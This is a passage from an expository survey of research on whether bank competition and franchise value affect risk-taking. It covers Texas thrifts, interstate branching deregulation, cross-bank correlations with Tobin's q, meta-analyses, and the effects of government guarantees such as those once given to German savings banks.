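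Jie Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, reports that two later studies found that the link between franchise value and risk depended on the years examined. Gan thought this was partly a result of using q to measure franchise value. Because q includes the value of deposit insurance, a reckless bank can have a higher q than its franchise alone would justify, which tends to hide the effect Keeley was looking for. Bad luck can also create a false effect. When loans go bad, the bank's share price falls, lowering q, and the bank looks riskier even if its managers did not choose to take more risk.

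Furlong and Kwan repeated the exercise for 1986 to 2003. Franchise value clearly restrained risk in the earlier years, when it was low on average, but did so less in the later years, when it was much higher. They point out that by then banks had built up more capital, and Congress had told regulators in 1991 to intervene sooner at weak banks and charge risky ones more for deposit insurance. The theory would predict this, since capital can substitute for franchise value.

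Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?*, estimated how many banks had a reason to gamble. They calculated each bank holding company's chance of failing within a year in the troubled years 1986 to 1992 and compared it with q. A higher chance of failure went with a lower q up to about 17 percent a year, and with a higher q beyond that. Only about 3 percent of the companies were past this point, and shareholders at nearly all the others stood to lose from extra risk. Banks with many loyal depositors, and so with more valuable charters, reached the turning point at a higher level of risk, as the hypothesis implies. A general fall in franchise values would therefore have changed the incentives of only a few companies, though a few reckless banks can do a lot of damage.

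### Savings and loans in the Texas property crash

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, are lenders that specialise in home mortgages. Their failures in the 1980s had several simultaneous causes, which national figures cannot separate. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1989) explained in a newsletter that the thrifts' own federal deposit insurer was insolvent and could not afford to close failed thrifts quickly, so regulators let them stay open. Congress had also allowed thrifts into riskier businesses, while banks and other lenders competed harder for mortgages.

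Gan chose to study thrifts in Texas. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and in the same year Congress cut the tax advantages of owning property. Office buildings in the region lost 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987. The average Texas thrift earned 0.22 percent on its assets in 1984 and lost 0.22 percent in 1986. The crash wiped out current profits for reasons outside the thrifts' control and left their owners with only future business to protect. Models such as Suarez's predict that thrifts with good prospects will then become as safe as they can, while the others will gamble.

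Gan first tested whether competition lowered franchise value, measured by each thrift's return on assets before the crash. Thrifts had traditionally lent only within 50 miles of their home office, so their competitors were mostly local. Among 187 urban thrifts, the coefficient on the logarithm of one plus the number of thrifts in town was −0.017, with a standard error of 0.006. By this estimate, if a second thrift opened in a town that had only one, the first thrift's return on assets would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, a drop of more than three times the average return. The number of bank branches in town made no clear difference. The effect was not significant among rural thrifts, but 85 percent of them had no rival thrift in town, so there was little variation in competition to study.

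The test measured risk-taking through two things managers controlled, direct investment in property and brokered deposits. A thrift might invest as little as $1,000 as a developer's partner and then finance the project with much larger loans, so even a small direct investment could indicate a large risk. Brokered deposits are collected by brokers from savers across the country and placed with institutions that pay high interest rates. Thrifts that wanted to grow fast relied on them.

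| | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of US, 1984 | Rest of US, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average direct property investment, % of assets | 0.96 | 2.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Average brokered deposits, % of assets | 3.96 | 7.68 | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of brokered deposits, percentage points | 11.8 | 24.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Texas thrifts took more risk on average, and the differences in risk between them grew, as the models predict. Thrifts with low franchise values were more likely to increase their risk. Among urban thrifts that survived to 1987, the coefficient linking predicted franchise value to an increase in property investment was −32.4, with a standard error of 15.1. Together with the first estimate, this implies that a second thrift in town made the first about 22 percentage points more likely to raise its property investment. The results for brokered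 deposits were similar but weaker. Gan found no such pattern among rural thrifts, which the crash had largely spared, so the pattern was probably not just a general feature of Texas thrifts.

Gan's study is the most complete test of Keeley's account, since it traces the effect of the number of competitors on franchise value and then on risk. But no law changed the number of thrifts in a town, so high profits may have attracted new ones. Gan points out that this would have hidden the effect of competition rather than created it. One year's return on assets is also a rough guide to future rents.

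Texas thrifts were also unusually free to gamble. When their federal regulator moved its district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, a quarter of the staff stayed behind, and examiners did not visit most of the thrifts between 1983 and 1985. The study therefore shows how much franchise value matters when little else restrains the owners. Furlong and Kwan's results suggest that it matters less under stricter supervision.

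### When better banks can grow

Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan reached a more favourable view of competition in 1998, after studying how banks performed before and after their states relaxed limits on expansion. As Furlong and Kwan report, loan losses and operating costs fell after states allowed statewide branching, and to a lesser extent after they let in banks from other states. Borrowers received much of the benefit through lower interest rates.

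Jayaratne argues that the old branching laws protected bad banks from good ones by limiting how large well-managed banks could grow. Once the states removed the limits, these banks expanded and took business from their weaker rivals.

Losses can fall in this way even if no bank becomes more careful. Suppose two banks each make half of a state's loans, and one loses 1 percent of what it lends while the other loses 3 percent. The average loss is 2 percent. If the better bank grows until it makes 80 percent of the loans, the average falls to 1.4 percent, although neither bank has changed how it lends. The franchise-value models leave this effect out because the banks in them are generally all equally well run.

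It is also unclear how much market power the banks lost. Furlong and Kwan note that even a bank with market power would charge less for loans if its costs fell. Jiang and colleagues add that concentration rose after the reforms, because banks that could now expand bought or replaced others.

Borrowers changed as well. Companies in states that opened to outside banks in the 1990s took less risk, on average, after those banks arrived, according to research by the accounting researcher Sudipta Basu described in the Fox School of Business' *To Bank or Not to Bank*. This resembles Boyd and de Nicoló's prediction that cheaper loans make borrowers safer. But the loans were cheaper partly because the new banks were more efficient and spread their lending over more places, so the result does not isolate the effect of competition. Large, profitable and diversified companies were the most likely to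 switch to the new banks. Older local banks may therefore have kept the riskier customers, so their lending could have become riskier even if lending across the state became safer.

Researchers found a similar puzzle in the Great Depression. States that allowed branching had fewer bank failures, yet individual banks with branches were more likely to fail. Carlson and Mitchener's *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* uses data on national banks in the 1920s and 1930s to explain how both could be true. Branching increased competition, which forced weak banks out of the system. The remaining banks could be stronger on average even if branching did not protect the banks that used it.

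### Distance from the new competitors

Jiang and colleagues thought that earlier studies measured competition too crudely. Researchers usually treated a state as closed until it first admitted banks from any other state, and as open from then on. In fact the states made separate deals with one another over many years. California admitted banks from Arizona, Texas and four other states in 1987, from Idaho in 1988, and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989. An Arizona bank was also more likely to expand into San Diego than into the far north of California, because banks find it cheaper to open subsidiaries nearby. For each subsidiary of a bank holding company, they therefore calculated

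competition = sum of 1 / ln(distance to state k),

counting every state k whose banks were free to enter and measuring distance in miles to its capital. A state 100 miles away adds 0.22 to the total, and one 800 miles away adds 0.15. They averaged the totals across each company's subsidiaries, weighted by assets, and took the logarithm.

This measure let them compare banks based in the same state in the same year. A local recession or a new state regulation would affect all of those banks, so it could not easily explain differences among them. The sample covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995, and the main measure of risk was the volatility of each company's share price.

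Jiang and colleagues found that banks facing more competition were riskier. The coefficient on competition was 0.59, and a bank at the 75th percentile of competition scored 0.82 higher than one at the 25th, which they translate into 48 percent more volatility. Eight other measures of risk gave the same result, including how far the shares fell on their worst days. When they used the older open-or-closed measure of competition, they found no significant effect.

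The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because the 48 percent figure probably goes beyond what the evidence supports. If each newly admitted state were 100 miles from one bank and 800 miles from another, the two banks would differ by 0.37 on the competition measure. Banks in the same state will usually differ by less than that, unless they own subsidiaries elsewhere. The estimate comes from these small differences, but the 48 percent figure is for a gap more than twice as large.

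Jiang and colleagues also looked at why risk rose. Competition reduced profits and charter values, as Keeley had argued. Banks earned a larger share of their income from activities other than lending, and lent more to new customers, whom they knew less about. In the published version (2023), they also report that banks lost pricing power and lent to riskier firms. These changes make it less likely that volatility rose only because investors were unsure how the new competition would turn out. Some of the increase may still have come from takeover rumours, since a bank close to an open border was an obvious target.

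*Competition and bank stability* (Goetz, 2018) studied the same wave of interstate deregulation and reached the opposite conclusion. Goetz measured how deregulation gradually lowered the barriers to entering urban banking markets. As these markets became easier to enter, banks became less likely to fail, had a smaller share of bad loans and earned higher profits. These results held when he accounted for mergers and for banks' expansion into new areas.

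### Towns of 6,000 people

An older law provides a cleaner comparison. Carlson, Correia and Luck explain that in the late nineteenth century, anyone opening a national bank (one with a federal charter) had to put up a minimum amount of capital, which was twice as high in towns of more than 6,000 people as in smaller ones. Bankers could not choose which side of the line a town was on, and a town of 6,100 people is much like one of 5,900, but opening a national bank would have been considerably harder in the larger town.

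*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) finds that banks in towns with the lower barrier to entry lent more and took more risk, and that the local economies did better. The extra risk was thus partly a trade-off for extra growth, and a town might reasonably have accepted it.

There was no federal deposit insurance at the time, so banks could not take risks at a public insurer's expense. National banks generally had only one office, so a new competitor was usually another small local bank rather than an efficient chain with loans in many states. The result therefore comes closer than the modern studies to isolating the effect of local competition. It strictly applies only to towns near the cut-off, in an economy very different from today's.

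### Why the results differ

Four of the studies measured both profits and risk, and their results are more consistent than they first appear.

| Study | Profits or franchise value under more competition | Risk under more competition |
|---|---|---|
| Keeley | Lower q | Less capital, dearer uninsured deposits |
| Gan (Texas thrifts) | Lower return on assets | More likely to gamble after the crash |
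| Jiang and colleagues | Lower profits and charter values | More volatile share prices |
| Goetz | Higher profits | Fewer bad loans, lower chance of failure |

Banks became riskier where competition reduced their profits and safer where it raised them. Goetz's result therefore contradicts the claim that competition reduces profits, but not the claim that banks with more to lose are safer. The pattern only weakly supports that second claim, because bad loans themselves reduce profits.

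Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between the threat of entry and the presence of rivals. Gan counted the thrifts in each town, which would have taken customers from one another. A law that opens a border creates a threat even if no outside bank enters. Managers who had faced little competitive pressure might respond by cutting costs and dropping bad borrowers, which would make the bank more profitable and safer. But Goetz, and Jiang and colleagues, both measured how open markets were to outsiders, so this difference cannot explain why their findings conflict.

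Goetz and Jiang and colleagues may have reached different results because they measured different outcomes. Goetz relied largely on banks' accounts, whereas Jiang and colleagues used share prices because managers can manipulate accounts. In *Competition and Bank Opacity*, Jiang, Levine and Lin found that interstate deregulation led managers to use less discretion in deciding how much to set aside for bad loans. Part of any change in reported losses after deregulation may therefore come from a change in how banks reported them.

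The comparisons also differ. Jiang and colleagues compared banks within the same state and year, which removed the effect of anything that influenced all of a state's banks equally. This avoids many errors, but it also leaves out any benefit that deregulation brought to the whole state. They can show that the banks most exposed to new competitors became riskier relative to less exposed banks in the same state, but not whether the state's banking system became more or less stable.

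The effects of deregulation also take different amounts of time to appear. Share prices can react as soon as a legislature acts, while a bad loan may take years to default and a well-run bank may need a decade to replace a poor one. A weak bank might gamble when it first loses its protection from competition, then fail or sell itself to a better bank. Competition would then make the state's banks riskier at first and safer later, so studies of different years could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

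Deregulation also let banks spread their loans across states. The bank from the first section has a Z-score of 5 and a standard deviation of returns of 2 percent. If it divides its lending equally between two states whose economies are equally volatile but unrelated, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 percent and the Z-score rises to 7.1. This diversification makes the bank safer without any change in competition or in how careful the bank is. Goetz's result held after adjusting for expansion, so diversification probably does not explain all of it.

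The evidence for the franchise-value hypothesis is strongest where competition meant little more than extra local rivals, as in the Texas and nineteenth-century towns. Branching reforms also let efficient banks grow. Furlong and Kwan found that size and operating efficiency were the main sources of charter value after the mid-1980s. The ten largest bank holding companies increased their share of the industry's assets from 35 percent in 1992 to 61 percent in 2004, and average charter values rose substantially even as legal barriers fell. Opening the market had not permanently destroyed franchise value, and much of what remained belonged to banks that could earn it without legal protection.

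## Correlations across banks and what they measure

Most studies of the franchise-value hypothesis compare banks with one another to see whether those with a high q take less risk. They use this method because legislatures rarely change banking law, whereas share prices and banks' financial accounts are published every year. Highly valued American banks looked safer in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but a study covering 1995 to 2023 finds that they were riskier.

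### Safer banks, 1986 to 1994

Demsetz and colleagues followed more than 100 US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. Together they held a little less than half of the country's banking assets. The researchers measured each company's q at the start of the year, and measured its risk by how much its share price fluctuated during that year. The average q was 1.02, so the average franchise was worth 2 percent of assets.

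A company with a franchise worth 5 percent of its assets had a share price about 18 percent less volatile than a similar company with no franchise. The estimate fell to about 14.5 percent when the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between companies. Franchise value reduced the risks that all banks share about as much as it reduced the risks specific to one bank. The researchers had reasons to think either kind of risk might fall less. A bank that specialises in lending to one industry may find it hard to diversify. Governments are more likely to help when many banks are in trouble at once, which gives banks less reason to reduce shared risks. The researchers suggest that banks may find both kinds of risk equally easy to adjust, or that these two effects may cancel out.

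They also found that the highly valued companies held more capital and spread their loans more evenly across property, consumer, business and other lending. These companies did not lend less overall or make fewer of the relatively risky business loans. By the study's estimates, a franchise worth 5 percent of assets would raise an average company's capital from 6 to about 6.4 percent of assets and lower its loan concentration (on a Herfindahl index of the four loan types) from 0.33 to 0.32.

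These changes are small compared with the 18 percent fall in volatility, and part of that fall may be arithmetic. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100 and debts of 94 on their books. One has no franchise, so its shares are worth 6. The other has a franchise worth 5, so its shares are worth 11. If both lose 1 on their loans, the first bank's shares fall by 17 percent and the second's by 9 percent, although the two banks made identical loans. In practice the franchise's value fluctuates too, which weakens the effect. Demsetz and colleagues adjusted for capital in one version, but they used book capital, which is 6 for both of these banks.

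The link between franchise value and risk does not seem to depend on who owns the shares. Gorton and Rosen had blamed entrenched managers for much of the risk-taking of the 1980s. In *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) included both franchise value and managers' shareholdings in one model, and franchise value still mattered.

### Franchises that disappear in a crisis

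Demsetz and colleagues thought that franchise value might restrain banks more reliably than capital does. A recession reduces capital, but a bank with unusually low costs will still have low costs, and so future profits to protect. But the economists Anthony Saunders and Berry Wilson argued in 2001 that franchise value rises in booms and falls when banks most need its restraint. In the base example, owners choose the safe project if their franchise is worth more than 4. If it is worth 6 in a boom and 3 in a slump, they choose the safe project in the boom and gamble in the slump.

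The crisis of 2007 to 2009 also fit the hypothesis poorly. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014) pointed out in *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* that many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises had bought new financial instruments and lost heavily on them. The paper is an early version of their model of profitable banks that borrow to gamble.

Around the time of the 2023 bank failures, franchises also helped banks in a different way, by offsetting losses from higher interest rates. Rates rose quickly in 2022, and banks that had bought long-term bonds and made long-term loans at low rates suffered large paper losses. But higher rates also made low-interest deposits more valuable. The San Francisco Fed cites estimates that US banks had lost $1.75 trillion on loans and securities by 2023, while their deposit franchises were worth about $1.7 trillion. It describes bank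 franchises as a stabilising force for this reason, and adds that the fear of losing them should discourage risk-taking.

The estimates are relevant only to the first of these claims. A deposit franchise, like a wide margin, can absorb a loss whether or not the bank's managers are careful. The franchise's value may also be a poor guide to the value of the whole bank when interest rates rise, because higher rates reduce the present value of a fixed margin on long-term loans.

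The deposit franchise also exists only while depositors stay, and *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can itself cause a run. Suppose a bank's assets are worth 92 after losses, its deposit franchise is worth 10, and it owes depositors 95. If everyone stays, the bank is solvent, with assets and franchise worth 7 more than it owes. If uninsured depositors account for 80 percent of the franchise and all leave, the franchise falls to 2 and the bank is short by 1. Each uninsured depositor therefore has a reason to leave before the others do, even if the bank could sell all its assets at once for their full value. If uninsured depositors accounted for only 40 percent of the franchise, the same run would leave the bank solvent by 3.

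Runs are more likely when interest rates are high, because the deposit franchise is then worth more and losing it does more damage. A bank could protect itself by holding shorter-term assets, but it might then become insolvent if rates fell. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that a bank needs enough capital to cover the possible loss of its uninsured deposit franchise. Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the country, relied heavily on uninsured deposits and failed when depositors withdrew them.

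### Riskier banks, 1995 to 2023

*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) challenges the hypothesis most directly. In a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, a higher q predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò concludes that the data contradict the hypothesis.

An earlier version of the work covered more countries. De Nicolò and Zotova (2022), in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, used 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017, of which 629 were American, 310 European and 197 Asian. They measured safety by *distance to insolvency*, which is larger when a bank's assets could fall further, relative to their usual fluctuations, before the bank became insolvent. Plots of the data suggested that the link with q was not a straight line, so they estimated

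ln(distance to insolvency) = a + b₁ × min(ln q − ln q\*, 0) + b₂ × max(ln q − ln q\*, 0) + controls

where q is the previous year's value. The coefficient b₁ gives the slope below a threshold q\* and b₂ the slope above it, and the data determine where the threshold lies. It came out at about 1, the point at which a franchise begins to have positive value. Above it, a higher q predicted a riskier bank. A higher share price would normally increase a bank's measured distance to insolvency, so the arithmetic that flatters highly valued banks in Demsetz and colleagues' data cannot explain this result.

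Pathan, Haq and Williams (2016), in *Does skin in the game help?*, also found a curved relation between franchise value and risk at large US bank holding companies. The curve was convex, so further increases in franchise value reduce risk less and less, and may eventually raise it.

De Nicolò and Zotova then asked where high values of q came from. They estimated each bank's rents from efficiency, from government guarantees, and from its pricing power over borrowers and depositors. For loans, they compared the rate a bank charged with the rate that would just cover its expected losses:

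competitive return = (r − p(1 − l)) / (1 − p)

Suppose a risk-free dollar returns $1.03, a borrower has a 1 percent chance of defaulting, and the bank loses 60 percent of the loan in a default. The competitive loan rate is then 3.6 percent. A bank that charges 6 percent earns a rent of 2.4 points, or 1.4 percent of its assets a year if loans make up 60 percent of them. Every kind of rent predicted a higher q.

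The 2025 paper also finds that banks with higher rents had higher operating costs. This resembles Berger and Hannan's finding that banks in concentrated markets controlled costs badly, and it suggests that some rents pay for inefficiency rather than going to shareholders. De Nicolò and Zotova's explanation is that a bank has to divide its effort between increasing its rents and managing its risks. In their model of a whole industry, weaker competition makes rents more rewarding to pursue, and banks become riskier in the long run.

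De Nicolò does not dispute that an owner with more to lose has a reason to be careful. The models in the 2025 paper include this incentive, but other effects can outweigh it when banks choose their capital, managers pursue their own interests and firms enter or leave the market. De Nicolò and Zotova calculated that in two standard models of a single bank, including one based on Marcus's, the hypothesis holds only if rents are unrealistically high. Protecting banks from competition would produce all these effects together, so the overall result matters more for policy than the incentive alone.

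### What else q contains

De Nicolò found that banks with higher rents tend to have a higher q, and that banks with a higher q tend to be riskier. This doesn't show that rents make banks riskier, because q also depends on other factors, and one of them may explain its correlation with risk.

Mispriced risk is an obvious candidate. Suppose the borrowers in the loan example have a 5 percent chance of default, but investors believe it is 1 percent because the economy is booming. The competitive loan rate is 6.3 percent, so a bank that charges 6 percent loses money on average. Until the defaults arrive, it appears to earn a rent of 2.4 percentage points, and investors bid up its shares. Its high q results from risk it has already taken. The estimate of its rents is wrong for the same reason, since researchers also have to judge the chance of default.

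The next table shows how this could reverse the correlation. Rents and mispriced risk are percentages of assets, and the figures are invented.

| Bank | Rents | Mispriced risk | q | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 2% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1.03 | 1% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1.05 | 6% |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1.07 | 5% |

Rents make banks safer in this example, since B is safer than A and D is safer than C. Rents also raise q. But the two banks with the highest q are the most likely to fail, so a researcher who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the hypothesis was false.

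Other components of q can be misleading in similar ways. Part of a bank's share price may reflect growth that requires taking risks, or a government rescue that the bank is likely to need. Furlong and Kwan add that looser rules on interstate banking may have raised some banks' value by making them more likely takeover targets. None of this value is a rent that careful management would protect. De Nicolò and Zotova tried to separate out some of it by estimating the value of guarantees and adjusting for asset growth, but they could not observe investors' mistakes.

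Errors can also run in the other direction, making a high q look safe when banks behave no differently. They can come from bad luck with loans, which may have affected Keeley's results, or from the arithmetic of share prices.

The balance between these errors probably changes over time. From 1986 to 1994 many American banks were recovering from bad loans, so a low q often meant that a bank had already been hurt. The years from 1995 to 2023 included the long boom before 2007, when a high q could mean that investors were underestimating the risks. This might explain why the correlation changed sign even if bankers' incentives stayed the same. Furlong and Kwan's explanation, that higher capital and stricter supervision reduced franchise value's effect on risk-taking, could explain a weaker correlation but not a reversed one.

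### Averaging hundreds of estimates

Many more researchers have skipped franchise value and related competition directly to stability. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?*, Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) collected 598 estimates from 31 such studies. The studies used different units, so they converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

partial correlation = t / √(t² + df)

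where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations. It runs from −1 to 1, and here a positive value means that competition goes with stability. An estimate with a t of 2 from 1,000 observations is usually statistically significant, but its partial correlation is only 0.06. By a common rule of thumb in economics, anything below 0.07 is too weak to count even as a small effect.

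The average was −0.001, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.023. Competition therefore had almost no relation to stability on average.

Zigraiova and Havranek checked whether researchers had held back results they did not like. If researchers report everything, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around precise ones. Instead, the less precise estimates leaned towards the view that competition is harmful, which suggests that some researchers had discarded results favourable to competition. In one version of the test,

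estimate = 0.044 − 1.671 × standard error.

The average standard error was 0.027, so the bias would have lowered the average by 0.045. Correcting for it gives an average of 0.044, which is still very small. Other versions of the test gave corrected averages between 0.005 and 0.086.

Reed and two colleagues then repeated the whole exercise, in Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*. They recoded the original studies and added 762 estimates from 35 others. The average was again −0.001. The evidence of publication bias was weaker, with only one of six tests significant. They also had trouble confirming which features of a study influenced its result:

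| Feature of the study | Change in the partial correlation, original analysis | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Measures stability by whether a crisis or bank failure occurred | +0.21 | Not confirmed |
| Covers only rich countries, rather than a mixture | +0.20 | Mixed |
| Measures competition by the H-statistic | +0.11 | Confirmed |
| Allows the effect of competition to follow a curve | −0.05 | Not confirmed |

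The *H-statistic* measures how far a bank's revenue rises when its costs do, since banks in a perfectly competitive market have to pass on higher costs in full. Zigraiova and Havranek found that studies using it were more favourable to competition. Results were less favourable, by 0.07, in studies using the *Boone indicator*, which measures how strongly profits flow to the banks with the lowest costs. The choice between these two measures shifted the estimate by about 0.18, far more than the average effect of competition.

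Concentration is a poor measure of market power, but 42 percent of the original estimates relied on it. Another 36 percent used the Lerner index, and 45 percent measured stability by the Z-score. Higher profit raises both the Lerner index and the Z-score, so a study that combines them will tend to find that market power makes banks safer, even if it doesn't make them more careful.

An average near zero could mean that competition does not matter. Zigraiova and Havranek acknowledge that it could also mean that good and bad effects cancel out, or that the data are too poor to reveal either. The theories predict some cancelling, because competition may make bankers less careful and their borrowers more careful. Because the average combines these effects, it cannot show whether franchise value restrains bankers. But it is evidence against the kind of large, general trade-off between competition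 and stability that policymakers have often assumed.

### Why countries differ

The effects may also cancel out between countries. Countries that opened their banking markets from the late 1970s onwards also had more banking crises, as VoxEU's *Bank competition and stability* notes, but the same reform need not be equally dangerous everywhere. The economists Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens examined these differences in a study published in 2013. They found that competition increased banks' incentive to take risks more in countries with

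- tighter limits on the kinds of business banks may do
- banks that closely resemble one another
- more generous deposit insurance
- better systems for sharing information about borrowers.

The first two conditions encourage banks to herd. If every bank must compete for the same kind of business, a fall in margins hurts all of them at once, and they are likely to respond with similar gambles. Shared credit records may matter because they show rivals which of a bank's customers are reliable, which rivals could not easily learn otherwise. The bank loses that advantage, so an increase in competition may remove more of its rents.

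Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens also considered a country that responded to the 2008 crisis with generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on banks' activities. The link between market power and soundness would be almost twice as strong there as in the average country. Competition would therefore pose a greater risk to the soundness of its banks, partly because of rules introduced to make them safer.

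Limits on banks' activities may also reduce charter value directly. González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under stricter regulation had lower charter values and stronger incentives to take risks. This need not contradict the American experience, in which strict branching laws were supposed to protect charters. Keeping rivals out of a bank's market protects its rents, whereas keeping the bank out of other businesses can reduce them.

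González's result held after adjusting for deposit insurance. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens found that deposit insurance makes the loss of market power more dangerous. The theory also predicts this, because franchise value may be one of the few things that deter a bank from gambling when insured depositors have no reason to demand higher interest from a reckless bank.

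## Public guarantees and firms too big to fail

Deposit insurance protects a bank's depositors, but a government may also rescue the bank itself. In 1984 American regulators guaranteed all the debts of Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank by deposits. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, indicated afterwards that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail. According to *Do “Too-Big-to-Fail” Banks Take On More Risk?* (Afonso, Santos and Traina, 2014), people have worried about banks that are “too big to fail” ever since. Such a bank may have a very valuable franchise but little reason to fear losing it.

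### Keeping part of the franchise

In the base example, the owners lose the whole franchise V if their gamble fails. Suppose that a rescue would instead leave them a share g of it. The risky project is then worth 3.6 + 0.6V + 0.4gV, so they choose the safe project only when

V > 4 / (1 − g).

If the owners would keep half the franchise, the threshold doubles to 8. If they would keep nine-tenths, it rises to 40, and if they would keep everything, no franchise is large enough to make them careful. When a rescue is uncertain, g is the chance of a rescue multiplied by the share it would leave them. A 50% chance of keeping the whole franchise therefore has the same effect as being certain to keep half.

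Growth can increase both a bank's rents and the share of them its owners expect to keep if it fails. Suppose owners are careful only if they would lose more than 4 for every 8 their bank borrows. Two banks each have a franchise worth 5 for every 8 borrowed, and nobody would rescue either, so both are careful. They merge, and with less competition the franchise rises to 7 for every 8 borrowed, but the new bank is so large that its owners expect to keep half of that if it fails. They now have only 3.5 to lose, so they gamble. They would have stayed careful only if the merger had raised the franchise above 8.

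### When a guarantee makes a bank safer

A guarantee can also make a bank more careful, because lenders who expect the government to repay them accept less interest, which makes survival more profitable for the bank. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) models a bank that chooses how carefully to monitor its borrowers. Some of its lenders can see how careful it is and set their interest rate accordingly. The others set a rate based on how careful they expect it to be, so their rate doesn't rise if the bank becomes careless. The guarantee covers only the lenders. The paper's formulas, with the figures from its numerical example, give the following chances that the bank's loans will be good.

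| Share of lenders who can see the bank's risk | No guarantee | All debts guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 61.5% |
| 38.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| All | 70.0% | 61.5% |

If every lender can see the risk, lenders charge a careless bank more interest, and the guarantee removes this penalty. There is no such penalty to remove if no lender can see the risk, and the guarantee then makes borrowing cheaper, which gives the owners more to gain from good loans. The direction of these effects matters more than their size, because a successful loan in the example returns seven times the amount lent.

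This result holds for a bank whose capital is fixed, for instance by a regulator's minimum. A bank that chooses its own capital normally has a reason to hold more, because lenders then charge it less. Lenders who expect a rescue don't offer this discount, so the bank borrows more and takes more risk. Cordella and colleagues found that this added risk outweighed the benefit of cheaper borrowing across a broad range of assumptions.

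The owners control the risk, so a rescue that pays them after a failure always makes them less careful. In the top row of the table, the guarantee would do no good if the owners of a failed bank kept more than about 12 percent of what they would have earned from success. A rescue that wipes out the shareholders preserves the benefit of cheap borrowing without making them less careful. Cordella and colleagues suggest replacing the bank's top managers and board as well.

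A rescue that protects owners can still make them more careful if it covers failures beyond their control. In the version of the base example where the firm repays 9.4 a year, its franchise is worth 6, and the owners are careful as long as it is worth more than 5.4. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each year of a slump that ruins even a careful firm. Because the owners may now lose the franchise even if they are careful, its value falls to 3.8 and they gamble. If the government promises to save the franchise in a slump, though not that year's profit, the franchise is worth 5.7 and the owners become careful again. Levy Yeyati and Cordella call this the value effect in *Bank Bailouts* (1999), a working paper published in a journal in 2003. They show that it can outweigh the temptation to gamble if the central bank commits in advance to rescues only in certain circumstances, such as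 a macroeconomic shock.

Another bank's failure can have the same effect as a slump. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, compare being careful in a fragile banking system to saving for retirement in a war zone. In their model, each of two banks chooses how carefully to lend, and the failure of one may bring down the other. If there were no risk of contagion, each bank's own loans might succeed 90 percent of the time. If one bank's failure has an 80 percent chance of ruining the other, both take less care, and by their formula the success rate of each bank's own loans falls to 64 percent. A guaranteed rescue removes the danger of contagion, and it makes both banks more careful if the owners of a rescued bank keep less than 29 percent of the profit they would have made from success. If the chance of contagion is 50 percent, that limit falls to 9 percent.

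A guarantee is therefore most likely to make a bank safer when lenders could not have judged its risk anyway, regulators set how much capital it holds, and its owners lose nearly everything if their own choices cause it to fail.

### German savings banks

Local governments own Germany's savings banks, and the state used to guarantee the banks' debts. It also had to give them enough resources to continue operating, so technically they could not become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees. Existing debts stayed guaranteed, most new debts could still be guaranteed until July 2005, and debts issued after that had no guarantee. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, used this change to test whether guarantees encourage risk. The change suits such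 a test because it resulted from a legal dispute in a fairly calm period. Governments usually introduce guarantees during a crisis, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the crisis.

The researchers used the accounts of 87,702 business borrowers at 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They scored each borrower's credit using its profits, sales and debts, with a higher score meaning a safer borrower. After the decision, the average score rose by 7.7 percent and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. Borrowers' interest rates also rose by 0.88 percentage points relative to the risk-free rate, even though the borrowers were safer. Savings banks dropped some of their riskiest customers and became stricter with new ones. The banks that had made the riskiest loans before the decision changed the most.

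Over the same period, the standard deviation of return on assets fell from 0.23 to 0.16 percent at savings banks. It rose from 0.14 to 0.29 percent at 877 other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, so a general move towards caution cannot explain the results. Gropp and colleagues conclude that the guarantees had caused substantial moral hazard.

This is strong evidence that these banks took less risk once they could fail. It is weaker evidence about franchise value, because the banks had no private shareholders and were legally required to serve their communities. Their franchises may also have lost little value. Yields on their bonds rose by only 0.06 percentage points around the announcement, while their borrowers ended up paying much more. If the banks' other costs did not rise by as much, they kept most of their rents and mostly lost their protection. In the base example's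 terms, g fell while V may have changed little, in which case the model predicts more caution.

### Rivals of protected banks

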